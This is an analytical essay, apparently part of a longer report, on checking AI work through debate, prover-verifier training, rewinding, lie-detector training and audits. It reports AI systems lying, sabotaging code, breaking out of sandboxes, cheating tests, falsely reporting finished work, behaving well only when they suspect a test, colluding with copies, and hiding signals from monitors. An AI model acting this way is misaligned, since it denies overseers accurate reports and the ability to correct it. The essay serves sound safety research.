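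Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This selection made AI judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser, as one would expect from choosing arguments for how convincing they are, but more accurate when they heard a debate. It helped both sides of the debate, but helped the side with the right answer more.

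The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. Human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. A reviewer could accept confident verdicts from a debate and send the remaining questions for a slower check.

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't help time-pressed judges answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debates between people worked better than a single adviser, but debates between AIs did not. The debaters' skill may explain part of this. When the human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were wrong, it was usually because the AI with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

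The debaters could also prove what the story said, because a tool marked each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues expect that without the tool, a liar could make up a different story. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text, whereas a future AI may reason in ways its judge can't follow. The researchers also made sure one debater always had the right answer, which nobody can do when the answer is unknown.

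### Training a checker against a sneaky generator

Developers can also train the checker on attempts to fool it. Kirchner, Chen, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems whose answers they knew.

They first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Then they trained a much larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier scored highly, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. They repeated this for several rounds, each time training a new verifier on solutions from all the provers so far. This is close to Leike's later proposal to train models to write subtle flaws.

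The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them, using three reward rules. After the first round, none of these provers learned to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two of the three kinds of attack kept working until the fourth round against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

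The researchers also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often right. A comparison model trained only to get the right answer was right even more often, but it began solving each problem several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became almost unreadable.

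With sneaky solutions, people's accuracy started fairly high but fell from round to round. The researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The result is still plausible, because the process retrained the verifier after each round of attacks but did nothing to prepare the people. The process protects a human reviewer only if she can rely on the verifier's verdict or the generator stays in its helpful role.

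Both the rewards and the verifiers' training depended on an answer key. Nobody has one for alignment research, so developers would need another way to determine when the sneaky prover had succeeded.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the main theoretical objection to debate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake that neither can find. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

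Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false. The debaters divide it into ten parts, divide the part the opponent picks into ten, and repeat this once more. An opponent that knows where the mistake is reaches it in three choices, but one that doesn't know has a one in ten chance at each choice, so it finds the mistake in one of every 1,000 debates on average. The judge then misses the mistake 99.9% of the time, even though the opponent is honest and as capable as the dishonest debater.

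If the opponent says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed or the opponent is dishonestly attacking a sound one. Heavy penalties don't easily solve this. If a successful lie earns one point, the penalty for getting caught would have to exceed 999 points for lying to lose points on average. An honest author who made one harmless slip would risk the same penalty, and training would need about 1,000 debates to produce a single example of a liar losing.

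To illustrate the problem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly find out that the number isn't prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To identify a range that does contain a factor, the opponent would have to factor the number, which is practically impossible.

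In this case, the opponent could win under different rules by showing the judge the test result, which is easy to verify. The problem is harder to avoid when the opponent's doubt comes from something it can't turn into a short argument, such as experience with similar cases.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Three of the same researchers avoided the problem in an earlier protocol by making the author write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For a program, that would mean documenting every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid this burden.

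The generator, called the prover, still divides its argument into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to say which part is wrong. The prover picks one part, says whether its estimate is too high or too low, and divides that part further. In the last round, a person checks what is left. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and loses points if it was wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

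In the 1,000-step example, the estimator gives each of the ten parts a 90% chance of being true, each tenth of a part 99%, and each single step 99.9%. If the prover bets that the 99.9% estimate is too low, it gains 0.001 points 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can also score in an opening round, but only if the estimator rates the prover's original claim as likely to be true, which it doesn't here.

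A dishonest estimator could express the same slight doubts about 1,000 true steps, and an honest prover would then gain only 0.001 points for each correct bet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise a useful reward only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then in a stable argument:

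probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If an argument has ten parts and fails when any one fails, ρ is 10. Now suppose 600 of 900 studies support a drug, and the claim is only that most studies do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of the 600 to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, the chain of 1,000 steps needs about 1,000 debates, which is no better than picking steps at random, while an argument with a ρ of 4 needs about 64. Mathematical proofs are usually chains, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking them with Lean and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

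If a prover has only unstable arguments for a true claim, it loses. This makes the procedure less useful but doesn't help a liar, because the protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability.

The protection also requires the estimator to use more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2 to the power of 3q when the prover divides its argument into q parts. This is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the prover would have to divide its argument into only a few parts at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough estimator exists, but their procedure for building one requires already knowing the right answers. Developers would have to find out whether ordinary training can produce one.

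The result is also an average over questions. In the best case, the theorem ensures that the prover answers almost all questions correctly, but it doesn't identify which ones the prover gets wrong. The paper's original version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof.

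### What a winning debater can still choose

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, a debater can influence what else she learns. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of an AI that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is to blame, although nobody asked about the cause.

They prove a result about a debate protocol in which one AI estimates a probability at each step of a long calculation and the other challenges any estimate that is too far off. Both AIs estimate by taking random samples, so the rules must tolerate small differences. A debater can use this tolerance to send a hidden message by making every estimate slightly too high for "yes" or slightly too low for "no". A small enough shift barely changes the debater's chance of winning, but over many steps the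 shifts add up to a clear signal. Halving the shift multiplies the number of steps needed to guarantee the same amount of information by about four.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent challenge either a single error or the average error over the last several steps. Averaging over 100 steps exposes a constant shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable from a single step, but it gives the judge more work. This counters only debaters that keep shifting their estimates in the same direction.

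The theorem is about how much information a debate transcript can carry. Holland and colleagues didn't test whether a debater's choice of evidence changes what people believe, though that worry motivated the work. In the simplest case, an opponent could mislead the engineer without sending a hidden message. After finding eight real flaws, it could report only a minor one, win the debate and leave her unaware of the flaw that matters most.

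### Rewinding the generator

Guan and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a truthful AI. It relies on restoring a saved state between questions, just as the engineer's repeated questioning of her AI system did.

Suppose an AI reads hundreds of pages of company records and claims that the company broke a law. Its conclusion follows, by a fixed rule, from 10,000 small judgements about the records, any one of which a lawyer could make herself. The conclusion would stay the same even if a fifth of the judgements were wrong, so if it is false, more than 2,000 of them must be wrong. If the lawyer checks 20 judgements at random, the chance that she finds no error is at most about 1%.

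A dishonest AI could get around this by changing its list of judgements as it learns which ones the lawyer is checking. So she saves the AI's state once it has settled on its judgements, and restores that state before each question. Because the AI never learns what else she has asked, its answers behave like a list written in advance. A similar procedure lets her check that the conclusion follows from the judgements without going through the whole calculation. Other proof systems use cryptography to hold the prover to its answers, but this slows the prover down and relies on unproven mathematical assumptions.

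This holds however much computing power the dishonest AI has, but only if it has no memory outside the saved state. If it could leave itself a note in a file or message another agent, it could work out what the lawyer had already asked. The conclusion must also survive a fair share of wrong judgements. If a single wrong judgement could reverse it, the lawyer would have to check nearly all 10,000.

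Guan and colleagues have tested the method only on simple problems. In one, the conclusion was a majority vote over up to 67 million automatic judgements about an image of a handwritten digit, and the checker looked up only about 80 of them. The researchers acknowledge that the checker could have estimated this vote just as easily by random sampling, without the prover's help. The method would be worth using for conclusions that combine judgements in more complicated ways.

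### Opponents that share the generator's weaknesses

The simplest way to get an equally capable opponent is to use another copy of the generator. But a copy is likely to share the generator's mistakes. If the generator wrongly treated the configuration file as harmless when it wrote the password program, its copy may do the same when it reviews the code, and then neither AI would point out the flaw to the judge. Models from different developers can also miss the same errors, as Iyengar found when the same wrong answers fooled most of eight AI judges.

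A generator can also exploit an opponent that resembles it. In the mathematics experiment, a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself, though poor training settings may also explain the result.

Collusion is a different problem, because the opponent knows about the flaw and keeps quiet. Debate should discourage this because one AI's gain is the other's loss, but that works only if the AIs want to win. If both copies would rather see the flawed program in use, the opponent can lose on purpose by arguing weakly. They may not need to communicate, since each can work out what a copy of itself would do. If they do need to, they could signal through small choices of the kind that Holland and colleagues studied.

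Developers could choose an opponent from another company, or an older and weaker model that they have more reason to trust. It would be less likely to collude but also less likely to find a subtle flaw. They could also plant flaws to see whether the opponent reports them. But an opponent that can tell planted flaws from the generator's own could report only the planted ones.

### Which guarantees need an honest opponent

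| Method | Generators it covers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate as first proposed | Any, in theory | An opponent that argues for the truth and can find the false step |
| Prover-verifier training | Those that use attacks like the ones tested | An answer key during training |
| Prover-estimator debate | Those that the opponent exceeds in computing power by a large enough factor | A well-trained opponent that tries to win, and few enough costly errors among the questions it gets wrong |
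| Rewinding | Any, however much computing power they have | A robust conclusion and no memory outside the saved state |

Only rewinding offers a guarantee against any generator without help from another AI. But like both forms of debate, it relies on a person to answer the last small questions correctly. If people consistently get some kind of small question wrong, a generator could build its argument on questions of that kind.

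Rewinding works poorly for the password program, because a single bad line among 10,000 can make it unsafe. The engineer could settle for a more robust claim, such as that the program behaves correctly on most inputs, and ask for enough tests to support it. But that claim could be true even if the program had a backdoor that responds to one input in a million. To find the backdoor, she would still need an opponent that can find it and will report it.

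## Can training keep the generator honest?

To find the backdoor, the engineer needs an opponent that will report it, but that opponent would be trained in much the same way as the generator. If that training reliably produced honest systems, she could believe the opponent, but she would also need it less because the generator wouldn't be hiding anything from her.

People who expect training to keep the generator honest have a good case. A language model first learns to predict text, and nothing at that stage rewards it for tricking its developers. Later training teaches it to be helpful and honest, and whenever a reviewer or an automatic check catches a lie, training makes that lie less likely. Developers can then reasonably trust the model to help check a successor that is only slightly more capable, and it reads faster than any person. Many such checkers would monitor a generator as it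 develops, and a deceptive one would have to get past all of them.

This reply rests on three premises:

1. A model starts out with no plan to deceive.
2. Penalising the dishonesty that checks catch makes the model more honest in general.
3. Each trusted model can help check the next one well enough for the trust to carry over.

### Where a plan to deceive could come from

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, largely accepts that models start out without such a plan. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he estimates a 1–5% chance that learning to predict text by itself produces a catastrophically misaligned model, down from 5–10% two years earlier.

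He worries more about the training that comes afterwards. In early 2024, he gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from reinforcement learning that happens to favour an untrustworthy character among the many a model can imitate. He gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, and he still finds that kind of training the most concerning.

Suppose a developer rewards a model for a company's profits over several years. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help earn profits, so training favours models that do both. Hubinger expects enough of this training to produce models that consistently pursue long-term aims. Such a model would have a reason to behave well during training whatever its aims were, because good behaviour keeps developers from changing them. Its scores would then no longer depend on its aims, so training would stop correcting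 them.

By his account, developers have done little training of this kind, so the good behaviour of current models is weak evidence against the worry. A commenter replied that most conceivable goal-directed systems might fake good behaviour, but developers don't pick one at random. They start from a model that has learned a detailed idea of goodness from human writing, and they can teach it early on to accept correction. The two disagree about how much of that goodness and acceptance of correction would survive heavy training on something like profit.

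We can therefore infer little from the premise about models at the end of training. Training on approval can also favour hidden errors even when the model has no plan to mislead the checker.

### Training penalises only what reviewers catch

As with Leike's two instructions about bugs, reviewers give the same feedback to a generator that never lies and one that lies only when nobody can tell. This leads to the charge of circularity: using training to remove hidden dishonesty seems to require a way of seeing it, which the engineer lacks.

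The objection shows only that training could teach concealment. Honesty may be easier to learn, because it doesn't require knowing what reviewers miss. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports an experiment close to the one Leike had called for, on what a model learns when reviewers catch most of its lies.

Each of the 65,000 examples contains background facts, a question, and two answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, a faulty filter has caused an entertainment app to recommend unsuitable material to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

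Cundy and Gleave trained a probe to detect the lies, using correct labels for 5% of the examples. They then simulated reviewers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the probe exposes it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share t of lies, a lie is worth on average:

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

If the probe catches more than a third of lies, a model that lies without taking the probe into account would earn a higher reward on average by being honest.

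| How the model learned | Lies the probe caught, measured on the original examples | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| Trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
| From ready-made pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

At a 57% catch rate, an ordinary lie was worth only 0.29 points, yet the model lied almost every time, so it must have learned to favour lies that the probe missed. Models that could try out their own answers lied in more than 85% of them when the catch rate was below roughly 70–75%. Models that learned from ready-made pairs couldn't experiment this way, and they lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates.

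A stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also helped. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the share of deceptive answers close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

For this fairly small model and these lies, training usually taught honesty when the probe caught nine in ten lies, but often didn't when it caught seven in ten. Reaching the higher rate required only a lower threshold on the same probe, which raised false alarms from about one in 1,000 honest answers to one in 100.

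The commenter who replied to Hubinger says this study made training against a model's internal activity seem much less worrying. However, even with a 90% catch rate, an undetected lie earned the most points. Cundy and Gleave think the models stayed honest because there were too few successful lies for the reward model to learn from. With a more accurate reward model, the trained models generally lied more. More capable models may also learn from fewer examples, although probes tend to work better on larger models.

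The researchers also had correct labels for the kind of lie they wanted to prevent, but developers can't label examples of a kind of concealment that nobody has recognised yet.

### Telling honesty from concealment

Cundy and Gleave could tell which outcome their training had produced because every lie contradicted facts they had supplied. A separate AI judge that took no part in the training counted the lies. To learn the same about a real model, developers need both cases where they know the truth and a check that the model hasn't adapted to.

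Suppose a model conceals a flaw in 10% of its programs, and developers examine 100 programs with a check that catches 60% of concealed flaws. The chance that they find nothing is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a clean result would be strong evidence of honesty. But if the model has learned to hide flaws that this check catches only 1% of the time, they would find nothing about 90% of the time, and a clean result would be very little evidence of honesty.

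A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported training two of OpenAI's reasoning models to consider a set of principles against covert action before acting. Covert action includes lying about work and withholding relevant information. After the training, covert action fell by well over 90% in their tests, though some serious cases remained. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert action less likely.

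To see why that matters, suppose a model acts covertly in a share c of cases when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises a share s of tests, then:

covert action in tests = (1 − s) × c

Suppose c is 10% and s is zero before training. Training might reduce c to 1%, or it might leave c at 10% and raise s to 90%. Developers would measure a covert action rate of 1% either way. But in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the first model would act covertly in 1% of cases and the second in 10%.

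Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models from November 2026 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment. A model could complete most of the scenarios only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than its recent predecessors that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

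Suspicion alone could explain the fall from 21% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested in about 85% of the scenarios where it would otherwise have broken out. That explanation is less likely because Claude Opus 5.5 broke out in only 3.3% of scenarios while expressing suspicion less often. However, a model can suspect a test without saying so.

### Auditing models with a planted secret

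Developers can test an audit by training some models to misbehave and seeing whether the auditor finds them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at Anthropic. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and mixed them with two benign versions.

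An automated auditing agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who also works on Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident that the three saboteurs were trying to sabotage the company, and less than 50% confident for each benign model. Random guessing would be right about all five one time in 32, but he had clear examples of sabotage from each of the three saboteurs.

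The agent's report and scores exposed only one saboteur. Its transcripts of the other two contained obvious sabotage and even statements of intent, but the overall summaries left these out. Their average scores didn't stand out either, because all five models occasionally misbehaved in more ordinary ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The agent would have caught the other two without his help if the benign models had been as well behaved as the Claude models that Anthropic releases.

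Nobody had trained these sabotaging models to hide from an auditor or recognise an audit, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. The result is therefore reassuring about models that sabotage openly. Treutlein and colleagues say the next step is to test models that conceal their aims.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and then trained the models not to admit to it. Before that second round of training, models confessed on about 9% or 51% of test prompts, depending on how they had learned the habit. After the more effective form of the training, they confessed on 1% or 2%.

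All 56 models still had their habits, but a developer who judged the second stage by confessions alone would have concluded that the problem was almost gone. The researchers caused this on purpose, though the circularity objection implies the same outcome when training penalises admitting a behaviour and not the behaviour itself.

An AI agent then investigated each model and offered up to ten guesses about its hidden habit. When the agent could only use ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50%. The agent easily found habits that showed up in almost every reply, but often missed those that depended on context, such as giving glowing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. It sometimes saw the habit but didn't recognise it as the one it was looking for.

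These figures and the sabotage audit measure different things. The AuditBench agent had no human partner, and it had to name a specific habit instead of saying whether a model was a saboteur. It also had ten guesses, and every model had a habit to find. Still, an agent that fails about half the time with its best tools can't yet replace the person who read the transcripts.

### Whether trust carries over to the next model

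Hubinger considers current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried. In his view, developers have so far met only the easy version of the problem, in which people can read what a model has done and see whether it was wrong. The misaligned models found so far were also easy to recognise, because they wrote down their reasons and misbehaved openly. The hard version begins when the work is too complex for people to judge or a model hides its aims well. Developers then lose the feedback that tells them whether a fix has worked.

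The commenter answers that developers never have to make that jump all at once, because a trusted model can monitor a successor that is only slightly smarter, and developers can learn from repeated failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls. The commenter cites the sandwiching experiments as support, but the chatbot in the early version had no instructions to mislead anyone.

If each model has a 95% chance of passing trustworthy behaviour on to the next, the chance that this works ten times in a row is about 60%. The odds are better if developers can notice a failure later and repair it. Hubinger mainly fears that they couldn't, because a misaligned model that helps build its successor could pass its aims on to the successor, even if it couldn't take over the world itself.

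He also thinks the gap in ability between one model and the next is growing. Another commenter objected that this depends on the measure used, since the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows exponentially while broader indices of capability rise roughly linearly. Hubinger agreed that this is tricky to measure. He added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people reviewing outputs directly to catch alignment problems. The chain of trusted models had therefore not yet had to work without people who could see the problems themselves.

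### What developers reported in 2026

Many models reason in writing before they act, and monitors can read this reasoning for signs of dishonesty. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that this monitoring has become less reliable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that used such instructions.

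It also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. To the extent that flags depend on reading a model's reasoning, the two findings are hard to separate. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. That would be a very large drop in detection for ordinary use, and Astra also did better in other OpenAI tests. But OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning.

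Astra also uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its work without writing it out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

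On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The tests caught this before release, as they should according to the training reply, but the newer model was evidently no more honest than the older one. False reports of actions are among the easier lies to catch because developers can compare them with a log, but a log would not show that a model had recognised a flaw in its program and kept quiet about it.

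OpenAI plans to look for the cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour and then use reinforcement learning to reward correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If a company retrains a model until some version passes its tests, those tests help determine which version it keeps. If each version that is still deceptive has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five such versions passes is 41%. Keeping some tests back for the final version would reduce this risk.

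Anthropic became slightly less confident in its own models over the same months. In July, in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026), it said it had rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. On 1 September, in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026), it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating was still low in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) on 22 September.

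In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular training these models had, and its alignment assessment. Each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on how independent the grounds are. Four independent pieces of evidence that each cut the odds by a factor of 3 would together cut them by a factor of 81. But if models recognise tests and behave well in them, more than one ground could fail for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

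Good average behaviour doesn't guarantee low risk either. In *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne notes that Anthropic called the model both its best-aligned so far and the one likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

Anthropic again rated the risk as low for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, though he disputes the company's view of how much its models speed up AI research. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says METR questioned the risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

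At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models until January 2027, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to protect its models better against theft and raise its alignment standards before training began, and it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by that January.

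## Is the deceptive generator the only case that matters for safety?

Most of the miss rates that researchers have measured come from generators that weren't choosing their errors to fool a reviewer. Some critics think such figures have almost no bearing on safety. Their argument goes like this:

1. The gravest failures would come from capable AI systems with aims of their own.
2. Such a system would choose outputs that it expects reviewers to accept.
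3. A reviewer's average miss rate puts no limit on how often she would accept those outputs.
4. Average miss rates are therefore weak evidence about safety.

The best-known critics stress different premises, and not all of them need the generator to be deceptive.

### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts that AI systems far more intelligent than people will kill everyone unless developers learn to give them the right aims. He doesn't think developers are on course to learn this in time. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try", because engineers normally learn from failures and this one would leave nobody alive to do so.

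He argues that a system that understands its situation can choose what it shows people, so developers can't rely on its behaviour to find out whether it is deceiving them. He doesn't expect reading its plans to help much either, because people could foresee every effect of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that field. They couldn't do this even with a hostile human of their own intelligence.

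Some of his other points don't involve deception. People who rate outputs make predictable errors, and a system that learns to maximise their ratings learns to exploit those errors. A plan can also depend on facts that its reviewers don't know. Someone from the thirteenth century couldn't tell from an air conditioner's design why the air comes out cold, even if the designer had hidden nothing.

### Wentworth's household goods

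In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to how easy checking is in general. He says that if he researched a random item in his house, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or flip-flops, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice.

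He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know what to pay attention to. This argument is about work selected because people approve of it, since the maker of a bad refrigerator doesn't have to be hiding anything.

One commenter answered that Christiano claims only that judging something is often easier than making something equally complex, not that every flaw is easy to spot. A buyer can be better off with a flawed refrigerator than with one she built herself. But Wentworth thinks one hard-to-check property is enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it. Whether a system is deceiving them could be such a property.

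### The replies to Leike

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about this in 2022, in the forum discussion of Leike's *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth asked readers to imagine every ten-page document that a reviewer would consider a good alignment proposal. He expected only a tiny fraction of them to actually be good, because that is a demanding requirement on top of looking good.

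Another commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising proposal picked at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising still wouldn't select for correct ones.

Christiano replied that the same counting argument would apply to human researchers and ignores how good the reviewer is. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but he thinks doing good work soon becomes easier when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics. Wentworth answered that people can often follow each other's reasoning, and that a human would find it hard to fake a whole thought process. He added that an AI might think so differently from people that it would find faking a readable line of thought easier than following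 one.

Leike worried that people with good ideas would struggle to convince others. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, expected the opposite problem, that people would too readily accept plausible but flawed ideas. He asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for hidden flaws and run the system.

Christiano thought it was clearly easier to recognise a good encryption system than to design one. In reply, Dai guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort people had spent learning to recognise a good encryption system. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure.

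Leike conceded that unaided people probably couldn't reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain. He was more optimistic about people with AI assistance.

### Serious harm without deception

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute challenge the first premise. They consider a future in which AI agents do most alignment research and none of them is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Before each new model, the agents and their human colleagues have to estimate how likely that model is to scheme. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could look convincing and still be badly wrong.

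The deceptive generator isn't the only case that matters for safety, because training on approval leaves errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes people wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

A third reason is that correct pieces of research can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the odds that the next model is scheming start out even, and ten papers each halve them. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have reached the same results for a scheming model. Then the chance of scheming is still about 9%, even if nobody made a mistake in any individual paper.

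Critics can correctly answer that the disaster in this story still comes from a scheming model. But honest researchers let that model through because of a wrong estimate, so it matters how well people catch honest errors. An ordinary error, such as reset links that never expire, can also do harm directly, though critics can reply, more convincingly, that a company can usually recover from such harm.

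### Whether honest systems come first

The second premise matters less if AI systems finish the necessary research before any of them can and would deceive reviewers. Christiano wrote in the 2022 discussion that weak AI systems that help with alignment were a significant reason for his optimism, but he warned that people might not be able to tell real progress from apparent progress. Another commenter guessed that AI systems would do useful alignment research for at least five to ten years before deception became a problem, since language models at the time showed no awareness of how developers trained them.

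That guess now looks optimistic. Models now often suspect they are in a test. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports from 2026 on how models respond to impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These lies each concern a single task and don't show that the models have a lasting aim. Models are therefore doing useful research while sometimes being dishonest, but it isn't clear that the worst case critics describe has occurred.

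Yudkowsky doesn't think honest but weak systems would be enough. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI would take a very powerful system, which would itself be dangerous. A commenter on Leike's proposal replied that Yudkowsky had never really explained why AI able to help with alignment would already be trying to kill people. The commenter gave roughly even odds that AI-driven improvement of AI would become critical before alignment had progressed enough.

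### How far an average can reassure

The third premise is right about rare flaws, but an average does limit how often a reviewer misses common ones. In the earlier formula, each product fᵢmᵢ (a kind's share of the flaws times her miss rate for it) is only one part of the average miss rate, so it can't be larger than the whole:

mᵢ ≤ average miss rate / fᵢ

The engineer missed 25% of the flaws overall, and 90% of the flaws were in the main code, so her miss rate there can't be above 28% (25% divided by 90%). Only 10% were in configuration files, and the same calculation gives a limit of 250%, so she could have missed every flaw in those files. The overall miss rate also sets no limit for any kind of flaw that ordinary generators hardly ever produce.

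A deceptive generator would look for flaws of those rare kinds. But the flaw must also serve its purpose, and many errors that reviewers miss wouldn't help it. Average-case results can therefore show that some attacks would be difficult, but they can't rule out the rest.

### One detection, and decisions that nobody can undo

A high miss rate may be tolerable if a single proven deception leads developers to withdraw the model. As the earlier calculation showed, even a reviewer who has a 10% chance of catching each hidden flaw will probably catch at least one of 22.

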